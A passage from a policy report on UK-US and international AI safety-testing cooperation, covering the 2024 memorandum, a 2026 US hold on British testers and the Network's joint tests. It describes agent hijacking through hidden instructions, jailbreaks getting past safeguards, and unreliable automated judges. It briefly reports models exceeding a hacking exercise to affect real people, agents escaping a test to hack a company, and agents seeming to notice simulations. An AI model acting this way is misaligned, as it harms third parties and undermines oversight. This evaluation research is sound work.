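The argument that danger will hold a rival back is less convincing. After 1983 the Soviet Union kept running its RBMK reactors despite knowing about the flaw in their control rods. After the 1986 explosion it modified the reactors but went on using them, and the last one at Chernobyl did not close until 2000. A government that badly wants a technology may accept the danger, and a resulting accident may harm people in other countries. Refusing to help is therefore a gamble that the rival will choose caution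 over speed.

The objections are also weak against a modest incident channel. Agreeing on definitions and contact details would not make Chinese or American models more capable, and neither side would have to believe every message. For example, an alert that a model had escaped its developer's control would give the recipient a reason to check its own networks, even if it doubted the sender's explanation.

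The two governments could test the channel by each reporting an incident that was already public. Neither would reveal a secret, and each would learn how quickly the other replied and whether its account matched the known facts.

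## The British and American agreement on AI testing

Britain and the United States trust each other far more than either trusts China, so they could attempt joint testing, which is harder than agreeing on definitions. In late 2024 their AI institutes jointly tested two American models before the developers released them. But the developers owned the models, and in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had tested them. Britain's agreement with the United States did not cover that situation.

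### What the governments promised in 2024

Both governments announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. On 1 April 2024 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding. According to the published summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to:

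- develop a shared approach to evaluating models
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- work together on technical safety research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information "across the breadth of their activities", in accordance with national laws, regulations and contracts.

Only the promise of a joint test includes a number, so it is the only one that an outsider can check with a simple yes or no. The others are hard to break. For example, two officials could briefly discuss staff exchanges, decide against them and still have kept the promise to explore them.

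The reference to contracts matters because an institute normally gets an unreleased model under an agreement with the model's developer. If that agreement forbids the institute to share its findings, the institute can withhold them from its partner while still complying with the memorandum.

Two weeks after the signing, Donelan told MPs that the institutes were already working to align their methods, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). As with the car-safety agreements of the 1970s, the memorandum may partly have given official status to work that was going on anyway.

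### Two models tested before release

The institutes shared test results within three months. In June 2024 Anthropic let the British institute test its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before release, and announced that the institute had passed its results to the American one under the memorandum. The American institute had no testing agreements of its own with developers until that August, when it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

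The two institutes then tested two models before release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They published their findings two to four weeks after each release. They examined each model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. For Anthropic's model, they also checked how well its safeguards stopped it from giving dangerous answers.

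The safeguards gave the clearest result. Methods of tricking the model that were already public got past them in most cases.

The hacking results were less clear. On a public set of 40 challenges, the American institute found that Anthropic's model solved 32.5%, one challenge fewer than the best earlier model, which had solved 35%. OpenAI's o1 solved 45%, including three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them private, and at its "apprentice" level of difficulty o1 did worse than the best earlier model.

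A model can do well on public challenges partly because the answers were in its training data, so a private set was useful as well. The institutes shared a plan and published joint reports, but each kept its own tests. This was a fairly loose version of the "shared approach" in the memorandum, but probably better than using a single set of tests. As with the nuclear simulation codes, institutes that all used one set of hacking challenges would share its mistakes.

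The joint reports reach the third level on the scale of results. There is little sign that they changed a decision about either model. The institutes had no power to delay a release, and they warned that their time and resources had been limited. Customers could use the models before they could read the findings.

Neither test strictly fulfilled the promise to test a publicly accessible model, because the public did not yet have access to either model. The institutes fulfilled it in a separate exercise in November 2024, when they joined other countries in testing a Meta model that anyone could download. Testing unreleased models was more ambitious than anything in the published summary, and it depended on the developers' consent.

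### Joint research and the 2025 technology deal

The best example of joint research came in January 2025, when the American institute published a study of agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows an attacker's instructions hidden in the emails or web pages it reads for its user. The institute first tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet against known attacks, the strongest of which worked 11% of the time. Specialists from the British institute then helped devise new attacks, and the strongest of these worked 81% of the time. Testing only the known attacks would have made the agent seem much safer than it was.

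Later that year both institutes dealt more with the companies than with each other, at least in the work that became public. By then the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one the AI Security Institute (AISI). In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker could combine them to take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and Anthropic said it had redesigned part of its safeguards after the institutes found ways around them.

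These fixes come close to the fifth level, because a developer changed a product after government testers found a fault. But each institute could have reported its findings to the company without an agreement between the two governments. The memorandum deserves more credit for the hijacking study, in which British staff directly improved an American test.

The institutes also use some of the same tools. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use AISI's testing software, Inspect. Anyone can download Inspect for free, so this too could have happened without the memorandum.

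The promise to exchange staff is the hardest to assess. In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal that again listed exchanging talent between the institutes, so they evidently still regarded it as something to work on.

The technology deal was another non-binding memorandum, covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. It also provided for the two institutes to work on measurement, standards and the abilities of the most advanced models. The governments had tied the memorandum to progress on a wider trade deal. In December 2025 the United States suspended the memorandum, complaining about matters such as Britain's food standards and its tax on digital companies, neither of which concerns AI testing. Including the institutes' work in a trade package may have drawn more attention to it, but it also gave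 American trade negotiators a reason to delay it.

### The hold on British access

The American government began controlling who could use the most capable models well before it turned to British testers. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreigners from using them, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. By July the administration was deciding which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

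On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences with looser safeguards than its general models. It offered the model only to approved American organisations and did not submit it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had left the British institute out before a release. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI continued to work closely with developers, "including Anthropic".

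AISI still had some access at that point. Jones reports that in the same week AISI tested OpenAI's Astra, which came out on 3 September and which OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. It is unclear whether AISI tested it before or after the release.

On 7 September, the artificial intelligence minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI's role was to work with developers to strengthen models before release (*Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan, 2026). He did not mention that the institute had just missed the chance to do this for one model.

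On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

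It is less certain which models the request covered. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, says it covered three models that the companies had launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Stan describes a request about new models in general and names only Mythos 5.1 as one that Anthropic had withheld.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), but got no immediate response from Trump's representatives or either company. The evidence for the reversal is therefore weaker than for the request, which a British official had confirmed. Butcher reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) that British ministers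 were by then preparing to call for international regulation of AI, and he expected this to lead to another fight with Washington.

### Were the American reasons good ones?

A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the request. One was that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports. A model that is good at finding flaws in software will find them in American government networks too, so it makes some sense to repair those networks before more people can use it. But a few dozen British government testers add little risk when the developer is already giving the model to a group of outside organisations.

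The other reason was that the developers were "American companies" and the administration had treated every new frontier model this way. Outsiders could not easily check this. The administration had finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. AISI tested Astra the week it was released, which fits the official's claim only if American agencies had finished with the model by then or AISI had to wait until the release.

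The official could have made a better argument for caution by asking whether AISI was ready to receive a more capable model, since it had already lost control of one. Over the summer, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and the safeguards that Anthropic normally applies to its general models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

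Narayan told Parliament that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar incidents of their own. He said AISI had stopped the relevant tests, investigated, published the results and begun to tighten its controls, including live monitoring and limits on internet access.

AISI published a further investigation of the incident on 23 October, alongside Anthropic's own, which shows that the two were still working together twelve days after the reported reversal. But Mythos 5 had been out since at least June, so the reports are not evidence that AISI was again receiving unreleased models.

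### Why Britain had no claim to the models

Neither government had promised the other access to unreleased models, so the memorandum would not have secured that access even if it had been legally binding. The developers did not sign it, and the American government did not own their models. The only joint test in the published summary was on a model that the public could already use.

Developers gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) access to their models voluntarily. AISI has no power to compel them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it that power would take legislation. It also makes arrangements with developers directly, such as the research memorandum with Google DeepMind listed among its featured work. These arrangements suit both sides in normal times, since the company gets free testing by specialists and the institute gets to see the model. But they give a company no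 reason to side with Britain when its own government asks it not to.

Formally, the White House also made only a request, but the US government had restricted exports of Anthropic's models three months earlier and could do so again. AISI had no comparable power. A company that refuses to give it a model loses some useful advice and perhaps some goodwill, whereas European regulators who doubted the Boeing 737 MAX could keep it out of European airspace until Boeing satisfied them.

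British politicians were already asking whether voluntary access was enough before Politico's report. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask Narayan whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), was about OpenAI agents that had escaped a test and hacked another company, and did not mention Mythos 5.1. In late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that he wanted an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks, according to Self's *Burnham* (2026). He planned to pursue it when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

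Parliament could require developers to submit a model to AISI before selling it in Britain, but such a law would be more useful for ordinary commercial models than for the restricted ones that worry governments most. Most developers would probably comply, because Britain is a valuable market. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain when it launched, so the law would not have applied. The American government could also forbid the export of a model, and the developer would then have to choose between breaking American law and staying out of Britain.

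### Did the agreement fail?

The agreement arguably failed because cooperation broke down when it was most needed. Mythos 5.1 was a powerful model with loosened safeguards, the kind that a second group of testers should see early. Britain is one of America's closest allies and had helped to improve American tests. Trump and Burnham had also met at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before Politico published its story. If Britain could not get access despite these advantages, a country with weaker ties to Washington is unlikely to do better.

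Defenders of the relationship can reply that access came back quickly by the standards of international agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, while the FDA and its European counterparts needed 14 years to solve their problem with trade secrets. Officials who know each other can sort out a dispute over the telephone, and the two institutes had been working together for more than two years.

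But 17 days is the time between two newspaper reports. The report of the reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, and developers released several important models in that time. Delay also does more damage here than in most kinds of information exchange. A factory inspection report is still useful six weeks late. AISI can also test a model after its release, but that is too late to get a fault repaired before anyone can exploit it.

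The cause of the reversal is also uncertain. British diplomacy may have brought it about, or the administration may have been growing more interested in AI safety generally. The Straits Times notes that two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents. The companies may have lobbied for the reversal, since they benefit from AISI's tests. The hold on any one model was always meant to end once American agencies had tested it, so Britain might have received Mythos 5.1 eventually even if the policy had stayed in place. The memorandum itself plays little part in any of these explanations.

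On balance, the agreement did most of what the governments had promised. The institutes ran joint tests, did useful research together and shared at least some results. The mistake was to treat two years of voluntary access as part of the agreement. Nobody had reason to notice the difference while the companies and both governments wanted the same thing. When their interests diverged, the arrangement failed much as Verdier would have predicted.

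Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should depend less on testing models before release. They suggest that it help build up Britain's private AI testing industry and do more research on subjects such as verification. Both ideas are sensible, but they would not replace early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves report that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models.

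AISI's leaders have since given another reason for early access, in a letter to Burnham that the government released in late November. They warned that developers were using AI to build their next models and wrote, according to Self, that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If they are right, British officials will need to know what is happening inside the American companies before a product is ready for testing, which the 2024 memorandum also did not cover.

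### Britain's arrangements with Canada and Norway

Two days after the reported reversal, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that their institutes began in May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers security standards, information sharing and technical cooperation. This cooperation includes regular exchanges on the abilities and risks of frontier models and on how to test them.

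Its most distinctive feature is that the two countries will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", meaning those of the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance already has secure networks, staff with security clearance and rules on handling secrets, so Britain and Canada do not have to build these for AI. An institute might hesitate to tell a partner how a model broke into a particular network if it had only ordinary email and a promise of confidentiality. The members also have some experience of working together on the subject, as they issued a joint warning about AI and cybersecurity in June 2026.

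Researchers without clearance cannot read what passes through intelligence channels, and neither can most of the people who would have to fix any fault reported there. Japan's nuclear regulator, for example, never passed the confidential B.5.b measures on to TEPCO. Under originator control, Canada would also need American permission before giving Britain an American agency's report. Such channels should therefore work best for sharing what British and Canadian testers discover themselves.

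Britain and Norway signed a broader and looser statement on 12 November. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers testing alongside computing infrastructure, defence and research policy. AISI and a Norwegian body called AI Norway are to share good practice on security and testing. On cybersecurity they will work through the two countries' national cyber agencies, which gives Norway, which is outside the Five Eyes, a route for more sensitive material. The ministers committed only to "explore collaboration" within their available resources, and stated that the text creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

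| | United States, April 2024 | Canada, October 2026 | Norway, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | At least one joint test on a publicly accessible model | Explore coordinated evaluations | Share good practice |
| Information | All activities, within laws and contracts | Regular exchanges, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | Knowledge of capabilities and risks, with cyber agencies involved |
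| Staff | Explore exchanges | Explore exchanges | No specific plan |
| Access to unreleased models | Not in the published summary | Not in the announcement | Not in the statement |

Both new texts are weaker on testing than the American one, which committed the institutes to a joint exercise. Canada and Britain were still only "exploring" staff exchanges more than two years after their first agreement. The Canadian arrangement is stronger on information, since it specifies how secret information will be shared.

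Canada and Norway cannot make up for a loss of American access, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies and neither country has more power than Britain to make them hand over a model. The three countries can compare findings on models that at least one of them has tested, if the developer's contract allows it.

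## The international network of AI safety institutes

Britain, the United States and Canada also belong to the Network, a larger group of ten members whose AI institutes test models together. It has run three joint testing exercises and published common guidance. Its members have learned a good deal about how to test AI systems, but no public evidence shows that their work changed a decision by any government or developer.

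### The founding in 2024

Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, as TIME reported. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, which chaired it. They first met in San Francisco that November. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted that China was not a member, although it had attended the Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

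The network's members took on no binding duties. Their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes a forum and uses verbs such as "aim" and "intend", which usually signal a non-binding text. According to the *FACT SHEET* from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, the members agreed on four priorities: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and wider inclusion and information sharing. They also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility. None of this requires a member to share a particular test result or to act on one it receives.

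Governments and charities also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as fake images and voices made with AI. Unlike the members of the nuclear programme FIDES-II, they did not pay into a common fund. For example, South Korea planned to spend $1.8 million a year through its own institute, and the American aid agency USAID announced $3.8 million for AI work in its partner countries, only some of it on synthetic content. A funder could therefore stop funding its part without losing access to the others' results.

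The joint tests were the Network's most substantial work:

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; Britain for hacking | Singapore; Britain for hacking |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Identified only by letter |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9 |
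| Size of main test | Three public question sets | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Main result | Up to 9.4 points between institutes testing the same model | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | 46% and 23% of tasks passed, on average |
| Disagreement between human and automated scoring | Not measured | Up to 18.9% | 15–36% and 23–41%, depending on the automated judge |

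### Three institutes, one model, different scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024 on a Meta model that anyone could download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the three tests: school mathematics problems, reading questions (some with no answer in the text), and general knowledge questions in 14 languages. The institutes knew that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to reveal much about a leading model, but they wanted to find out whether all three of them would get the same score.

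At first, the three institutes' results did not match. In mathematics, all three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. The American institute scored the model at 96.4% and the British one at 94.8%, but the Singaporean one scored it at 89.9%. The teams exchanged code and logs and reviewed the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the text and how much text it let the model write. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

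The reading scores differed for another reason. The institutes had deliberately tried different approaches. Britain gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute had the model reason step by step, refined its instructions and got 82.7. None of these scores was a mistake, but if the governments had agreed to treat any score above 80 as a cause for concern, only the American result would have passed that threshold.

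The pilot is a good argument for joint testing. Singapore's first score looked plausible and might have been accepted if two other institutes had not tested the same model.

### Safeguards in ten languages

A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. Singapore and Japan led an exercise on this problem, and the network's members presented it in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

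The members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the prompts on the French model Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model, the automated judge, marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. People at the institutes who knew the language then marked the same answers, and their verdict overrode the judge's if the two differed.

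On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues name both models but do not say which got which score. Results in other languages were generally within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, one by about 8% and the other by about 14%.

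The automated judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. The disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, the judge passed a harmful answer because it began with a warning. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge passed this answer, but the human annotator thought it encouraged an invasion of the man's privacy.

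Disagreement this large matters because the two models' average scores differed by only about 11 points. An institute that relied only on the judge in Japanese could easily have ranked two similar models in the wrong order.

The right answer to some prompts depended on the country. One prompt, meant to test respect for copyright, involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotators pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada, so a request to copy it there was harmless. Countries with different laws can share such a test but will sometimes need their own marking schemes.

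The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warned against taking the results as a sign that any system was unsafe or ready for release. The members had run most of the tests only once, and some languages had very few annotators.

### The agent exercise in detail

An AI agent uses tools such as email and a web browser to carry out a task, so a failed safeguard can cause harm directly. The members tested agents in an exercise that they published in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on hacking. The United States did not take part, although the hacking strand used testing software that its institute had written.

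The fraud and leakage strand had 156 tasks, of three kinds:

- **Malicious requests (93 tasks).** The user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport.
- **Hidden instructions (38 tasks).** The user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained an instruction to steal data or money.
- **Risky but innocent requests (25 tasks).** In one, the user asked the agent to post some messages from a file, and one of the messages contained a password.

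The members took most of the tasks from public collections and translated them into eight languages. They also translated the tools, which were programs that simulated actions such as sending an email or moving money. This was harder than translating questions, because if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the agent could fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. In one, the user told the agent to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and ask a customer to use a fake link to change their PIN for M-Pesa, the company's mobile payment service. Both agents refused in English, which counted as a pass, but complied in Telugu, which counted as a fail.

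For each task, human annotators and two automated judges reviewed everything the agent did, including its reasoning and tool use. An agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright, and failed if it carried out even part of the request. If a task contained hidden instructions, the agent had to ignore them and do what the user asked. On a harmless task, it had to finish safely or ask for clarification, and it failed if it refused or could not operate the tools.

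Model A, the larger agent, passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks depending on the language, with an average of 46%. Model B, the smaller one, passed between 14% and 35%, with an average of 23%. These figures are much lower than in the multilingual exercise, but not every failure was harmful. In English, the agents failed about 30% of the innocent tasks because they could not carry them out. A useless agent that refused every request would have passed all 93 malicious tasks and failed the other 63, scoring almost 60%, well above Model A's average. The French institute warned that a single pass rate for such different tasks was extremely difficult to interpret, and recommended a separate rate for each kind of task.

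An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. On leakage tasks, Model B did eight points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian annotators thought it was just worse at following hidden instructions written in Farsi. They expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. Similarly, Model A left the harmful activity half-finished in 36% of the Telugu fraud tasks, compared with 14% of the English ones.

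Most differences between languages are too small to be reliable. The main results rest on one run, and with 156 independent tasks, chance could move a pass rate near 50% by about eight points in either direction. Model A's drop of about 25 points from English to Telugu is too large for chance to explain. The Korean comparison is also fairly convincing because it matched each task with its translation. Fifty results passed in English but failed in Korean, and nine did the reverse.

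#### How well the automated judges did

One automated judge, Model C, gave verdicts that differed from the human annotators' on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language. For the other, Model D, the range was 23% to 41%. One judge rated a request to transfer money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another case, both agents gave a customer fraudulent payment instructions in English and in Telugu, but Model D passed them in Telugu after failing them in English.

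The judges were usually too lenient, but not always. The Japanese institute compared one judge with human annotators on English tasks. The judge passed one of the agents on 66% of the malicious requests, while the humans passed it on 49%. On tasks with hidden instructions, the judge passed the same agent on only 26%, while the humans passed it on 66%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out when averaged, so a judge's overall pass rate can look about right even when its individual verdicts are poor.

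The agents sometimes seemed to know that the situation was not real. One invented an identity, used it to apply for an American Social Security number, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. The annotators found at least seven such cases in English. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation may take risks it would avoid elsewhere, or avoid risks it would otherwise take. More realistic tools would therefore make the results easier to trust.

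#### The hacking strand

To find out which details of the set-up affected the score, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two other models, E and F, 119 hacking puzzles and up to ten attempts at each. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made little difference, and doubling the amount of text the models could use hardly helped. The choice of puzzles mattered far more, because both models did much worse on the harder set.

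Some of the puzzles were faulty. The instructions for one referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this. On the easier set of puzzles, a keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Models can often work around such faults, and keyword searches raise false alarms, but an institute that looked only at the scores would have underestimated both models. The final report's summary also mistakenly attributes to Model F a finding about Model E, which did worse when its answers were made more random.

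Seah and colleagues stated that the exercise examined testing methods, not how safe the models were. They identify the models in the fraud and leakage strand only by letter. This was fair to the developers, because many of the tests turned out to have problems. But it also means customers cannot use the results to choose a safer agent, and no developer faced public pressure to fix its agent.

### Who ran the tests

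The members' roles in the exercises differed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) used the published reports to compile 29 records, each covering one institute's work in one exercise. The lead institutes always ran the models. Australia also ran models in two exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU in one each. The paper found no documented case in which Kenya or Canada ran a model. Kenya wrote its own fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them on its platform and supplied the instructions for marking them.

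This division of labour saved effort because the models only had to answer each question once. However, an institute that has never run a test may struggle to repeat it when a new model comes out. Adan and colleagues call this a gap in control as well as resources. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's important limits. An institute whose role is "not documented" may still have run models, since the label means only that the reports do not mention it. Seven of the 29 records are blank because the report on the pilot names only its three leads. The documents also cannot show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models. Canada is a rich country with many AI researchers, so it may well have preferred to concentrate on languages.

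Published sources disagree about Japan's role in the agent exercise. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan among the leads, while Adan and colleagues record it as a contributor that ran no models. If the Australian page is right, Japan is an exception to the finding that leads always ran the models. But the page may be wrong, because it names the same three leads as for the previous exercise.

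Adan and colleagues also point out that automated scoring in the agent exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They argue that the tools worked worst in the languages of the participants with the least control over them, but accept that their records cannot establish a causal link. The evidence for a link is weak. Singapore, which led the strand, was responsible for Hindi, and in the multilingual exercise the judge did worst in Japanese, the language of one of the leads. Mandarin may also have been among the least reliably scored languages in the agent exercise, since Australia's annex to the report gives disagreement rates of 52% and 65% for the two judges on leakage tasks, though those rates are partly the result of tasks that the annotators had marked as impossible to assess.

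Regardless of who had control, an institute that wants to use an automated judge in Kiswahili needs Kiswahili speakers to check it first, and Kenya was the member that could provide them.

### Inspect, the shared software

Kenya would not need to buy or write software to run its own tests. Britain's free program Inspect gives a model questions or tasks, records what it does and scores the results. Singapore's Moonshot is also free, and both come with many public tests. The main remaining costs are computing power and skilled staff.

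The institutes' use of Inspect is the clearest example of the Network changing how its members work. In the pilot, they used both programs and spent time working out why their results differed. For the hacking tests in the next exercise, they agreed beforehand to use Inspect and common instructions. They reported that this sped up their review of the results because everyone could read the same logs.

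As with the nuclear codes, sharing one program can also mean sharing its errors. Singapore's low mathematics score in the pilot was noticed because the other institutes had set up the test differently. If one institute repeated a sample of each test with separate software, the members could catch such errors and keep most of the benefit of Inspect.

### The change of name

The members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator. The UK government described the change in a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, in which the word "safety" appears only in the old name. The trade publication MLex noted the word's removal in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes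 renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

There is good evidence that the members were retreating from safety. In 2024 they wanted a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations". They now speak of measuring what advanced AI can do, building trust and encouraging people to adopt it. The American account, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), describes US participation as aimed at practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and does not mention safety.

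The members also seem less sure about risk than they were at the start. When they founded the network, they agreed to establish a shared scientific basis for risk assessments. Fifteen months later, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* included among its open questions whether testers should use "risk models", which explain how the ability they are measuring could lead to real-world harm.

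The change can also be seen as a decision to concentrate on what the members do well together. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents it this way, as a response to the growing importance of sound testing methods. The three joint exercises support this view, because all of them were about method even though "safety" was still in the Network's name. The pilot, for example, tested a model on school mathematics. The focus on method also fits Verdier's view of what networks do well.

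Dropping the word "safety" may have helped keep the United States involved. Its institute had removed the word from its name in 2025 and stayed out of the agent exercise that summer, but it hosted the San Diego meeting in December. A testing group is probably more useful if it includes the country where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

The network's change of name made little difference to the joint tests, but it narrowed the members' ambitions. The founding priorities included common approaches to interpreting tests, which would have helped governments decide when a result should worry them, a question that better measurement alone cannot settle.

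### The guidance of July 2026

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first common guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), covers existing automated tests. It is for third-party evaluators, the companies and other bodies that test AI models for governments and businesses.

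Much of the advice matches problems that the members had met in their own exercises. Under the guidance, evaluators should always score answers in the same way, since otherwise they may be measuring differences in their own software rather than in the models. They may vary the instructions to find the most a model can do, but should record every change and its effect. If a model does the scoring, they should compare its scores with human judgement on a representative sample. They should also avoid tests that have become too easy, or whose answers a model may have seen during training.

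The advice is sensible, though it draws heavily on a draft by the American institute. This suggests that the United States still has considerable influence over the Network's methods. Members have also published their own papers on unsettled questions, including the Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED).

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists what the guidance leaves out, including agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, and the interpretation of results. The network's members had already tested safeguards in ten languages and spent months on agents. An evaluator who followed the guidance could reliably score what a model knows, but would get no help deciding whether the model was too dangerous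 to release.

Starting with automated tests, the easier subject, is defensible. New evaluators will probably run them first, and the agent exercise showed how much remains unsettled about testing agents. The members plan to work on agents next, but until they publish that guidance, their common advice does not cover the systems that can do the most damage without a person's help.

### Did anyone decide differently?

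No public evidence shows that a government refused or delayed a model, or that a developer changed one, because of the Network's work. The reports on the three exercises, the members' announcements, and the study by Adan and colleagues record no such case. Vij and colleagues advised developers, for example, to train and test models on material written in each language instead of translated from English, but there is no published account of Google or Mistral acting on their advice. The Network has therefore reached only the third level on the scale of results, a joint product.

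The design of the exercises made a higher level unlikely. The members named the models they tested only in the first two exercises, and those models were already public, so nobody could have used the results to decide whether to release them. The British and American institutes ran their 2024 joint tests of unreleased models outside the Network. Britain's role as coordinator also did not protect its access to unreleased models in September 2026.

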